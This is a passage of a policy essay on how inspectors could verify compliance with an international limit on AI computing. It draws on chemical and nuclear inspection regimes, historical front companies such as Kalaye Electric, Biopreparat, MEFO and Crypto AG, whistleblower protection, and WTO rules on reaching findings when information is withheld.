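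The OPCW's staff cannot start such an inspection themselves. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that they had "no authority to act" on their own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

The same statement shows that evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, experts from Syria's fallen regime told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the new Syrian authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. The new government promised to investigate.

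The right to demand an inspection may deter cheating even if it is never used, because a cheater cannot be sure that nobody will use it. But a lack of requests does not prove that the right deters, since governments might make none because they think the procedure is useless. Suppose a hidden training run is worth $100 million to C, and exposure would cost it $1 billion. The risk of exposure deters C only if it is above 10 per cent. If C sees a 5 per cent chance that anyone will demand an inspection, and a 60 per cent chance that inspectors would then find proof, the risk is only 3 per cent.

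An AI agreement should therefore make short-notice inspections routine. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and neither had to accuse the other of anything to use one. With a similar quota, a visit to C's building would be ordinary, and the accuser would not have to explain where its suspicion came from.

### What nuclear inspectors may do

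The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, whose reporting duties raised the problem of private research, also gives inspectors the right to enter sites. The model text in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) sets out how this right varies by location.

| Place | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
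|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | Look round, take samples, measure radiation | The protocol allows no substitute |
| A reported laboratory or factory without nuclear material | The same, and examine production and shipping records | The state must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means, without delay |
| Anywhere else the agency names | Take environmental samples first, and look further if these do not settle the question | The same effort, which may include access to neighbouring places |

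The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice with its reasons. Two hours' notice is enough for another building on a site where inspectors are already working. If the agency has a question about a declaration, the state usually gets a chance to answer it before inspectors ask to enter, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state can request managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the arrangements must still let inspectors get credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

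The provision for private places was a compromise. According to Rosenthal and colleagues' reconstruction of the negotiations, Spain and Japan argued that parts of the draft conflicted with constitutional protection of private property. Australia and others insisted that national law was no excuse, as the secretariat had insisted about reporting. Britain proposed the phrase "every reasonable effort" to satisfy both sides, and the negotiators dropped all mention of constitutions from the access rules.

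If State A said that a judge had refused a warrant, it would still have to offer something else quickly, such as samples from the street outside or the owner's shipping papers. But the soft rule also covers laboratories that the state itself funds. State A would have to report such a laboratory in full, yet it could still say that it was unable to let inspectors in.

If a state refuses, the agency's head can call for a special inspection, which may need the governing board's approval, according to *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017). If the state still refuses, the board can report it to the UN Security Council.

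In environmental sampling, nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for tiny particles of nuclear material. The particles are so hard to remove that samples from one private Iranian workshop showed enriched uranium even after a refurbishment. A deleted training run leaves no comparable trace in a data centre. The nearest equivalents are records that the company doesn't control, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings.

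By October 2024, 143 states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*. But the states with nuclear weapons have negotiated their own versions. China's and Russia's give inspectors no physical access to any facility, and the American version excludes activities of direct national security significance. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for AI, have therefore never accepted the access they support for others.

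### Inspectors with rights against companies

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which shares its institutions with the European Union, binds companies directly through its 1957 treaty and the regulations under it, without needing national laws to do so. Operators of nuclear plants report to the European Commission, whose inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people involved with nuclear material.

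If a company resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. National authorities must then get the inspectors in. The Commission can also punish the company. In 1990 it put a German fuel maker, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration for four months after the company mistakenly shipped uranium to the United States.

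Under such a system, State A's foreign ministry could not cite C's property rights to keep inspectors out. However, Euratom's inspectors have no rights over material that a state has assigned to defence, and the system relies on a court whose orders the members already obey. The United States and China have no such court and show no wish for one. A small group of allies might be able to set up a similar system. Chip suppliers could also secure some access by contract, selling only to companies that promise to admit inspectors.

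### When inspection exposes too much

Governments have a serious reason to resist inspection even if they are not cheating. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors need to see enough to catch a violation, but that what they see may also help an enemy attack. A deal is possible only if inspections can be thorough enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman found this obstacle in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had some reason to fear the UN inspections, since American intelligence used them to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials, and American and British aircraft bombed the country in December 1998.

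Data centres are vulnerable in similar ways. A visitor learns where the transformers and cooling plant are, and if the host is careless, someone could copy a model worth billions of dollars.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They asked how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which exposes more secrets if the technology is widespread. Cooperation is least likely where both are true, and AI chips seem close to the worst case. The same server can be used to write advertisements and pick bombing targets on the same day, and one cloud company may serve both banks and the defence ministry.

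The usual answer to concerns about secrecy is managed access, which limits what inspectors can see. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors can likewise count chips without seeing what the chips are used for. If a limit covers all chips, they also don't have to distinguish military from civilian use. Managed access is a convincing answer for commitments about quantities, but a much weaker one for a commitment not to train a particular kind of model. Inspectors would then need evidence about the computation itself, and the hardware that could provide it without exposing the model is not ready.

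### Inside C's data centre

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors can learn a good deal without access to the weights.

| What inspectors examine | What they learn | What C keeps secret |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of chips in randomly chosen servers | Whether the declared chips are there | Anything stored on the machines |
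| Power supply and cooling | Roughly how many chips the building could run | The purpose of the work |
| Cables between servers | Whether the chips could train one large model together | The data in the cables |
| Job records with the names removed | How many chips each job used, and for how long | Code, weights and customers |

To read the serial numbers, C's staff could unplug a server's storage and start the machine from a clean disk while inspectors watched. The inspectors would bring the disk, and C could examine it beforehand, much as states may check the equipment that OPCW teams bring.

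Inspectors don't have to test every machine. C's 16,000 declared chips fill 2,000 servers at eight chips each. Suppose C has moved 100 of them to a secret site and left empty casings in the racks. If inspectors test 60 servers that they pick at random, they have about a 96 per cent chance of opening at least one empty casing:

1 − (probability that all 60 are real) ≈ 1 − 0.044 ≈ 0.96

C therefore has to expose only 3 per cent of its machines, but the inspectors must choose which ones, because C would never pick an empty casing.

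Setting the notice period is harder. C's unregistered building holds about 188 servers, and C only has to remove 63 to get down to the registration limit of 1,000 chips. If two technicians can remove a server in an hour, four pairs could remove all 63 in 16 hours. The five days' notice that chemical plants get would therefore be far too long, and even the IAEA's 24 hours would be too long. Two hours might work for a site that inspectors already visit. For a new site, the agreement could require State A to stop and record every vehicle that leaves as soon as the request arrives. This relies on State A's police, so a satellite should also watch the road.

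If State A's army rents a hall in the building, State A will probably refuse inspectors entry to it, and the American exclusion shows that it would not be the only state to do so. The agreement could let a state close off such a hall on condition that every chip delivered to the building still counts towards the state's total. Inspectors could then check the rest of the building, but they would have to rely on suppliers' records to know what is in the hall.

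### The site that D rents abroad

D's chips are in a landlord's data centre in a third country, and State A cannot authorise anyone to enter it. Foreign inspectors need the host government's consent to work there. The landlord controls access to the building, D controls the rented machines, and the landlord's other customers may have contracts that keep outsiders away from theirs.

If the host has joined the agreement, it has already consented, its own law can compel the landlord and D, and State A has no say. If the host has not joined, nobody can compel the landlord. Even if State A's duties cover computing that it controls abroad, they give inspectors no right to enter a building in another country. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a member with a facility in a non-member's territory to take all necessary measures to get inspectors in and, if it fails, to show that it took them.

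At home, State A could order C to hand over D's lease, electricity bills and login records, and let inspectors interview the engineers who use the chips. It could also order C, as D's owner, to give the tenant's consent. If the landlord still refused, State A would have done everything it could.

It would be better to settle consent to inspections before anyone signs a lease. An agreement could forbid companies in member states from using large numbers of rented chips unless the landlord has accepted inspections in the contract and the host government has approved them in writing. C set D up in secret, so it would be unlikely to ask for such a clause. But using the chips without one would itself be a breach, and inspectors could prove it from the lease and C's login records without entering the building.

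## Learn from front companies that were found out

C's lease and login records could prove a breach, but inspectors who had never heard of D would not know to ask for them. Investigators have had this problem before with front and shell companies. In the five cases below, the first suspicion came from very different sources, and in most it came late.

### The watch factory in Tehran

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, revealed a secret uranium enrichment site at Natanz. It claimed that Iran managed the project through a front company called Kala Electric, usually known as Kalaye Electric ("electric goods"), according to the Wisconsin Project, an American organisation that tracks weapons programmes. In February 2003 the group gave the location of the company's workshop in Tehran. When the IAEA asked to visit, Iran replied that the workshop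 was a watch factory that also made a few parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005). The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* also mentions the watch-factory label.

The company belonged to Iran's state nuclear agency. Iranian engineers moved their centrifuge research there in 1995 and tested centrifuges with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. Iran should have declared those tests, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) explained in June that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made centrifuge parts.

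Iran used this gap. It admitted making parts, denied using any nuclear material, and refused to let inspectors take samples because it had no Additional Protocol in force. In March it let them into part of the workshop but kept one building shut, saying it was a store and nobody had the keys. It opened the whole site in May but didn't allow sampling until August. By then the premises had changed considerably. Iran said it was turning a store into a laboratory, and the IAEA warned in its August 2003 report that the work might make the sampling less accurate.

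The samples nevertheless contained particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, that did not match Iran's declared stocks. Iran also had to change several of its other statements, as the IAEA's November 2003 report shows.

| Iran's first account | Reason for doubt | Iran's later account |
|---|---|---|
| The workshop used no nuclear material | The particles, and experts' view that Iran could not have got so far without testing uranium gas | It tested centrifuges with uranium gas |
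| 1.9 kg of imported uranium gas had leaked through faulty valves | Inspectors had found a cylinder lighter than declared and thought a leak implausible | The missing gas went into the tests |
| The programme began in 1997, using published information | The machines resembled an early European design | It began in 1985, and drawings arrived through a foreign intermediary around 1987 |

In early October, Iranian officials were still saying they had scrapped the workshop's centrifuges. At the end of the month, they showed the centrifuges to the inspectors.

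Most of the highly enriched uranium particles found in Iran had probably not been enriched there. Iran blamed imported parts that were already contaminated, and by its November 2004 report the IAEA thought the evidence tended to support this for much of the contamination. According to Iran Watch's *Pars Trash Company*, later samples from another country's centrifuge parts, reportedly Pakistan's, also supported this explanation. The samples from Iran still mattered because they showed that its declarations were incomplete and forced it to give a fuller account.

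Kalaye's cover lasted about eight years, and two disclosure rules could have shortened that. An Additional Protocol would have required Iran to declare that it was making centrifuge parts and given inspectors a right to take samples. The country that sold Iran the uranium gas in 1991, reportedly China, confirmed the sale only after repeated questions from the IAEA. If it had been reported at the time, inspectors could have weighed the cylinders years earlier.

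Iran's supposedly full nuclear disclosure of October 2003 left out a contractor. In January 2004, after more questions, Iran acknowledged that its nuclear agency had hired the owner of a private company in Tehran to develop a more advanced centrifuge. He had made seven rotors and asked a European dealer about buying 4,000 magnets. Iran said it had meant to report this work later, under the Additional Protocol. A search for state shareholders might well have missed him, but a duty to list the nuclear agency's contracts would have covered him. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) adds that Iran bought goods, mainly for its nuclear fuel work, through companies not directly associated with the nuclear agency or the defence ministry, which disguised the final user.

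Lists of suspect names also go out of date. In May 2003 the exile group named eight alleged front companies, including Kalaye. It later claimed that Pars Trash, a Kalaye subsidiary that had stored undeclared centrifuge equipment, changed its name after the IAEA inspected it. Inspectors who track directors and addresses would be more likely to notice such a change.

### An altered date in Iran's archive

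In 2004, Iran declared a uranium mine and mill at Gchine, in the south of the country. It described the site as a civilian project and said that a contractor, Kimia Maadan, had built the mill for its nuclear agency. According to Iran, the company had no other project, ran into financial trouble, stopped work when its contract ended, and left the company register on 8 June 2003. Iran gave the IAEA a document to support that date, which the IAEA mentioned in a February 2008 report.

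Ten years later Israel seized a large archive of nuclear documents in Tehran. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Gchine Coverup*, examined one page of it, an official notice dissolving a company called Kimia Maadan Natanz. The typed date is 7 February 2002. Above it, somebody has written 8 June 2003 in blue ink, the date Iran gave the IAEA.

Iranian officials number these notices, so Albright and Burkhard looked up the numbers of others.

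| Notice | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Another company | 7 February 2002 | 32/40478 |
| Kimia Maadan Natanz | 7 February 2002 typed, 8 June 2003 handwritten | 32/40479 |
| Two other companies | 8 June 2003 | 32/9117 and 32/9148 |

The company's number comes directly after one from February 2002 and is far from those from June 2003. The numbering seems to restart each Iranian year, which begins in March, so a June notice should have a low number.

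According to Albright and Burkhard, the motive was to hide a military project. Other papers in the archive describe Gchine as part of a nuclear weapons programme and record a decision to transfer it to the civilian agency in 2003. A contractor that was still working for the civilian agency that June would make the site look civilian from the start.

They conclude that the typed dates are "more likely to be true, or at least closer to the truth". The numbering makes that a strong conclusion, but other parts of the argument are weaker:

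- The company on the page is only likely to be the one Iran described. A register gives its founding date as 2 May 2000, while Iran told the IAEA 4 May. In favour of a match, the man who wound it up was called Haratian Nezhadi, and the IAEA had information that a Mr Haratian ran Kimia Maadan.
- Albright and Burkhard had not seen the document that Iran gave the IAEA, so they could not show that it was a forgery based on this page.
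- They could not find the company's notice in the official online database, whose search function seemed faulty.

The archive also reached researchers through Israel, which wanted to discredit Iran's account, although Israel could hardly have arranged the numbers in an Iranian database. Somebody in Iran probably changed the date to fit the story told to the IAEA. That does not prove that Gchine supplied uranium for weapons. In 2015, before the archive came to light, the IAEA had concluded that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount of nuclear material before 2006.

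The false date had gone uncorrected for at least ten years when Israel took the archive. Iranian companies must announce their dissolution in certain national newspapers, so inspectors could have asked for the newspaper itself. An AI agreement should let inspectors get such records directly from the company register, along with the entries before and after them. If State A claimed that D had closed before a limit on computing took effect, a copy of the record supplied by State A would be poor evidence.

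### Soviet weapons research under a civilian name

The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1974 under a civilian agency for the microbiology industry. Biopreparat made real vaccines and drugs, but generals ran it and the defence ministry paid for its secret work. At its height it employed around 30,000 people, many of whom knew only about their own part of the work.

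An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have exposed the wider programme. Spores from a military plant killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for more than a decade about whether to believe it. The American government was suspicious, but it had no access to the site or the patients' records.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He could explain the organisation's purpose, which photographs of a drug factory would not have shown. British and American experts visited several institutes in January 1991, and their hosts denied everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had described. That year, President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

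Britain, Russia and the United States then agreed on a system of visits known as the trilateral process. British and American teams went to some of Biopreparat's sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to American and British ones, including plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. The governments could not agree on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the process had collapsed by the mid-1990s. Russia's main military biological sites have never opened to foreign inspectors. The defectors had exposed the civilian front, but without a right of access, inspectors could not check whether all the work behind it had stopped.

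The cover held for 15 years. If each research institute had been required to report who funded it and who appointed its director, the Soviet government would have had to reveal the defence ministry's role or lie about it at dozens of sites. It would probably have lied, but Pasechnik's first interview would then have proved a breach at his own institute. Under the same rule, an American or British AI laboratory with a defence contract would have to report the same information.

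### Germany's hidden arms bills

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having an air force. The Nazi government paid for much of its early rearmament through a dummy company called the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft ("metallurgical research company"), or MEFO, which did no research. Large industrial firms, including Krupp and Siemens, set it up in 1933 with a capital of only 1 million Reichsmarks.

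An arms manufacturer that delivered guns received a bill, MEFO's promise to pay later, instead of cash from the government. The manufacturer could sell the bill to a bank because the German central bank had undertaken to buy it. The bills nominally ran for three months, but holders could renew them for up to five years. To outsiders they looked like ordinary commercial credit, and the debt stayed out of the published budget.

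By 1938 MEFO owed about 12 billion Reichsmarks, or 12,000 times its capital. Nobody would have lent that much to such a company without a state guarantee. The Allies' arms inspectors had left in 1927, but foreign observers could see that Germany was rearming, especially after it announced conscription and an air force in 1935, so by then the company mainly hid the cost. The full details came out only after Germany's defeat, from captured records and the Nuremberg trial of Hjalmar Schacht, the central bank's former president, who was acquitted.

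A duty to publish state guarantees would have covered the central bank's promise, and MEFO's accounts would have shown a ratio of debt to capital that no ordinary company could sustain. Inspectors could check the same ratio for D. Renting 1,500 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $26 million a year. A landlord who signs such a lease with an unknown company that has $10,000 in the bank has presumably received a guarantee or a large deposit from somebody, and should have to say from whom.

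### The cipher company that two spy agencies owned

Crypto AG, based in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for a little under $6 million. They hid the purchase behind a Liechtenstein law firm and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates. The agencies had many of the machines built with weak encryption so that they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought the company's products. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

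Crypto AG had real customers and profits, and most of its staff had no idea who owned it. A few engineers noticed the weaknesses in its machines. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the owners. The *Baltimore Sun* reported on the company's links with American intelligence in 1995, but many customers kept buying. In February 2020, 50 years after the CIA and the BND bought the company, the *Washington Post* and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the whole story, using the two agencies' internal histories.

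A register of the company's real owners would have exposed it only if Swiss officials had been willing to publish what they knew. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the ownership since 1993.

The Crypto AG case is a warning for verification itself, although the company broke no arms limit. If inspectors rely on devices that monitor chips or network cables, the inspected state will wonder who owns the company that makes them. A share register won't settle that question, so both sides would need to examine the design and take apart randomly chosen units. They might prefer to build the devices together.

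### What gave the fronts away

| Case | Hidden for about | First useful lead | Strongest later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | 8 years | Tip from an exile group | Uranium particles, a cylinder lighter than declared |
| Kimia Maadan's date | 10 years or more | Seized archive | Numbers on official notices |
| Biopreparat | 15 years | Defector | Second defector, Russian admission |
| MEFO | 12 years | None in time to matter | Captured records |
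| Crypto AG | 50 years | Doubts among staff and customers | Leaked agency histories |

Physical traces were important only for Kalaye, where the material, uranium, is hard to clean away. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors still found uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites, while a fourth had been extensively cleaned, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency concluded that the three sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s (Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025).

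Leaked papers gave the fullest picture, but they arrived long after anyone could have acted on them. Inconsistent records are more promising for AI. Inspectors found the missing uranium gas by weighing a cylinder, and a chip balance relies on the same kind of comparison. Nobody has to take a risk to provide this evidence, though inspectors have to know which two records to compare.

Informants gave the decisive early leads on Kalaye and Biopreparat, but they can also be wrong or lie. In October 2003 the IAEA followed up press reports of enrichment at an industrial complex in western Tehran and saw no sign of it. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion. An informant's account should therefore be enough to start an inspection, but not to prove a breach.

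### Informants in AI companies

Biopreparat's record suggests that frightened people rarely talk. It had 30,000 employees for 15 years, or roughly 450,000 person-years, before its first important defector. If 30 of C's engineers used D's chips and talked at that rate, one would come forward about every 15,000 years. AI engineers would probably talk more often, because they change jobs often, go to conferences abroad and have friends at rival firms, while Soviet scientists could seldom travel and faced a charge of treason if they talked.

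Suppose each of the 30 has a 1 per cent chance a year of reporting D. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 26 per cent:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

If better protection raised each engineer's chance of informing to 3 per cent, the chance that at least one would inform would be about 60 per cent. The real figures would be lower in a loyal team, because colleagues influence one another, but protecting informants could still achieve more than adding several inspectors.

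One of several gaps in existing whistleblower protection is that private contracts can discourage staff from speaking out. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms. The next month, current and former employees of leading AI companies pointed out in an open letter that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Similarly, if State A's law does not forbid C to exceed the internationally agreed limit, an engineer who reports C may be unprotected because C has broken no law.

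Informants are harder to protect when the company is hiding something for the state, because the government that should protect them wants them silent. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that his country had developed a new kind of nerve agent. Although Russia was about to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, it arrested him and charged him with disclosing state secrets. It did not drop the case until 1994. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had long argued that disarmament treaties should require states to pass laws giving citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international body.

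An AI agreement could adopt a modest form of Rotblat's idea. Each party would ban companies from breaking the agreed limits, void any contract term that forbids staff to report a breach, and protect reports made directly to the agreement's inspectors. Governments will object that spies could use this channel to pass on trade secrets or military plans. It would help to limit protected reports to a short list of facts, such as a site's location, the number of chips and the name of whoever pays.

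The protection should cover more than engineers. Crypto AG's engineers could see that the encryption was weak but not who owned the company. Likewise, C's engineers would know that they were using undeclared chips, but an accountant or bank clerk would be more likely to know who paid for them. The landlord's technicians might know only that an unfamiliar tenant's machines ran constantly.

None of this would make reporting safe in a police state. The UN Security Council went further in 2002 and gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis abroad and take their families out with them. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, was reluctant to use this right because he did not want his team to become a defection agency. The right to interview people is still worth having. When inspectors asked about Kalaye's centrifuge tests, Iran had no detailed technical reports to show them, but the man who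 had led the work produced his personal notebooks.

### Fronts that nobody has exposed

All five cases are known because somebody found them out, so they make exposure look faster and more likely than it is. Suppose states set up 100 fronts in the same year and each has a 4 per cent chance of exposure every year. After 20 years, about 56 would be public. All 100 would last 25 years on average before exposure, but those 56 would have lasted an average of nine years, and a historian who studied only them might conclude that fronts seldom last much longer.

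The sample is also biased towards fronts that left certain kinds of evidence, such as uranium residue on walls or a large bureaucracy's written history of its successes. A small AI front with a dozen loyal employees, no unusual materials and no archive could leave none of the evidence that exposed these five. The absence of a proven AI front on the scale of Biopreparat therefore shouldn't reassure inspectors.

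Random inspections give a less biased picture, because inspectors also visit companies that nobody suspects. If they inspected 60 companies chosen at random from the register and found no fronts, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the registered companies were fronts. This assumes that a visit would expose a front, but inspectors who visited Kalaye Electric in March 2003 did not see inside one of its buildings.

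## Reach a finding when information is withheld

In March 2003 Iran kept inspectors out of one building at Kalaye Electric by saying that nobody had the keys. Most refusals are more plausible. Suppose inspectors ask State A for cloud firm C's job records and for the papers of its shell company D. State A's foreign ministry replies that C is a private company, so the government cannot answer for it. C replies that it would help, but State A's data law forbids it to send such records abroad. Both replies may be true, but the inspectors still have no records.

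Withholding a document is also safer for a cheat than forging one. Researchers could question the altered date on Iran's company notice because they had the document. If inspectors could reach no finding without the missing records, cheats would withhold them. But treating every refusal as proof of guilt would condemn companies that have legitimate reasons for secrecy.

### Replacing a missing answer

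Trade investigators routinely face this problem. IEP Bocconi's *Facts Available, Limited Cooperation, and EU Anti-Subsidy Investigations* sets out when Article 12.7 of the WTO's subsidies agreement lets them decide a case on the "facts available". A government or company must have refused access to necessary information, failed to supply it within a reasonable time, or significantly impeded the investigation. The investigators then use whatever else they have, such as published accounts or the complaint that started the case.

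The WTO's Appellate Body limited this power in disputes over Mexican duties on American rice (2005) and American duties on Indian steel (2014). Investigators must choose facts that reasonably replace the missing ones, and weigh all the evidence on file, including any incomplete answers the company gave. The company may end up worse off than if it had answered fully, but investigators may not choose facts to punish it.

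For example, suppose state bank B refuses to show the contract for its $1 billion loan to C. C's accounts show $100 million of interest a year, and its private lenders confirm that they received $70 million of it, at 7 per cent. The other $30 million must have gone to B, so B charges 3 per cent. At the private lenders' rate B would receive $70 million, so the support is $40 million a year. An investigator can soundly use this calculation in place of the contract. Assuming that B charged no interest would raise the support to $70 million, but C's accounts contradict that figure, so the extra $30 million would be a punishment for withholding the contract.

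American law is harsher and lets the Commerce Department choose facts adverse to a party that does not cooperate to the best of its ability. Chiang (2018), in *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and WTO's Anti-Subsidy Regime*, studied 45 American duty orders against China. In a 2016 investigation of stainless steel sheet, the department decided that the Chinese government had withheld necessary information. It therefore inferred that the steel makers' suppliers were public bodies, that the support was aimed at particular firms, and that the market for the suppliers' goods was distorted. Chiang thinks investigators can properly reach such findings by drawing inferences from other evidence on file.

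In DS379, the department had also failed to get information about how China's state banks assessed loans, but the Appellate Body upheld its finding based on the other evidence. An inspector could likewise treat C's refusal as one piece of evidence among several.

China had little success when it challenged 42 uses of adverse facts in DS437. The panel rejected the claim. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling in December 2014 because the panel had examined the instances too briefly, but could not complete the analysis itself. Other countries obtained clearer limits. In 2020 the Appellate Body upheld a ruling for Canada against the American practice of automatically treating aid that officials discovered during an audit as a subsidy they could tax. Korea won a similar dispute before a panel in 2021, but the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer had any members. In 2015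 Congress had told the department that it need not estimate what an uncooperative company's subsidy rate would really have been.

Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), a newsletter article, argues that the EU is just as severe. By its account, Chinese banks withheld loan records in a case about coated paper around 2010, and the European Commission substituted the interest rates of lower-rated companies in Taiwan. EU courts largely supported the Commission in this and later cases. China has little private lending for comparison, so using a foreign benchmark isn't necessarily a punishment. According to IEP Bocconi, EU law also has safeguards that require officials to warn a party about the consequences of not cooperating, accept imperfect but usable answers where appropriate, and cross-check a complainant's figures where practicable.

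WTO panels can draw inferences too. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil complained that Canada was subsidising sales of Bombardier's regional jets. The panel asked for details of the financing a Canadian state lender had arranged for one airline, and Canada refused because it thought the panel's confidentiality rules were too weak. Under the WTO's dispute rules, the *DSU*, a member "should respond promptly and fully" to such requests. The Appellate Body held that this is a duty and that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal as part of ordinary reasoning, not as a penalty.

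But the panel had chosen not to draw an inference from the refusal, and the Appellate Body let that decision stand, although it said it might well have drawn the inference itself. Brazil therefore failed to prove this part of its case. An AI agreement that merely permitted inferences could produce the same result whenever the people deciding were cautious, so the agreement should specify what follows from a refusal.

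### The emails on Nuctech's servers

The case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, most clearly shows the conflict between an investigator's demands and the law of a company's home country. The European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* traces control of the company through a listed parent, Tongfang, and the China National Nuclear Corporation to the Chinese government. Ownership was therefore fairly easy to establish. The Commission wanted to know whether grants, tax breaks and cheap bank loans had helped Nuctech win contracts in Europe.

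European Commission officials raided Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries from 23 to 26 April 2024 under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. They asked for several employees' mailboxes, and the subsidiaries replied that these were on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission told them to preserve the emails and hand them over. In May the subsidiaries asked a court to annul the inspection decision and suspend it in the meantime.

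Nuctech's Warsaw and Netherlands subsidiaries argued that the Commission could not extend its powers to China, and that handing over the emails might break Chinese laws on data security, personal information and state secrets. Breaking the state secrets law carries up to seven years in prison. In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court refused in August 2024 to suspend the decision, finding that the subsidiaries had not shown that they were unable to open the emails from their own laptops, that the emails contained state secrets, or that anyone had asked the Chinese authorities for permission and been refused. The president added that if storing data abroad were a defence, companies would store it abroad to frustrate investigations.

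The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected an appeal on 21 March 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). The court treated possible Chinese fines as a financial loss and found the risk of criminal punishment unproven or too uncertain. This ruling and the one under appeal concerned only whether to suspend the decision. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025. The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026 and had not ruled by mid-June. Nuctech's lawyers, in VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), describe a dispute over 21 archived mailboxes and whether data in China counts as "accessible" to a European subsidiary.

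By then the Chinese government had intervened. On 15 May its justice ministry declared the Commission's cross-border demands improper and barred any organisation or individual from carrying them out or helping to do so. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, also complained that the EU had pressed Chinese banks for large amounts of unrelated information. The justice ministry issued a second notice on 19 August, over an investigation of the online retailer JD.com, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026).

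The notices rest on a government decree that took effect in April. *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech* (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decree lets affected Chinese parties sue those who help a foreign investigator, and lets the government freeze the assets of foreign helpers. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026), the JD.com notice is not meant to stop the investigation itself, but it does not specify which information companies must withhold. A company can apply for an exemption, though no public precedent shows how officials would decide.

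Nuctech's subsidiaries lost in 2024 partly because they could not show that China had forbidden them to hand over information. A company in their position can now cite a government ban, though Geopolitechs doubts that this will sway the EU's judges. If a company withholds necessary information, Article 16 of the regulation lets the Commission decide on the facts available and treat the company as having received a benefit.

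Western governments have passed similar bans. France made it a crime to give certain commercial documents to foreign courts without going through official channels. In 1987, in a case about a crashed French aircraft, the US Supreme Court held that American judges could still demand them. China can also fairly object that it never agreed to the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. State A could not make that objection because it would have signed the AI agreement, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. If State A banned C from answering, the ban would be the act of a ministry, so an accuser would not have to prove that C was acting for the state.

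### What the IAEA reports, and who decides

The IAEA has wording for cases where inspectors know too little. For years it reported that it could not provide "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" in Iran. This describes the limits of the inspectors' knowledge without accusing Iran of a breach. It is still serious, because the agency tells most other states every year that it found no sign of diversion.

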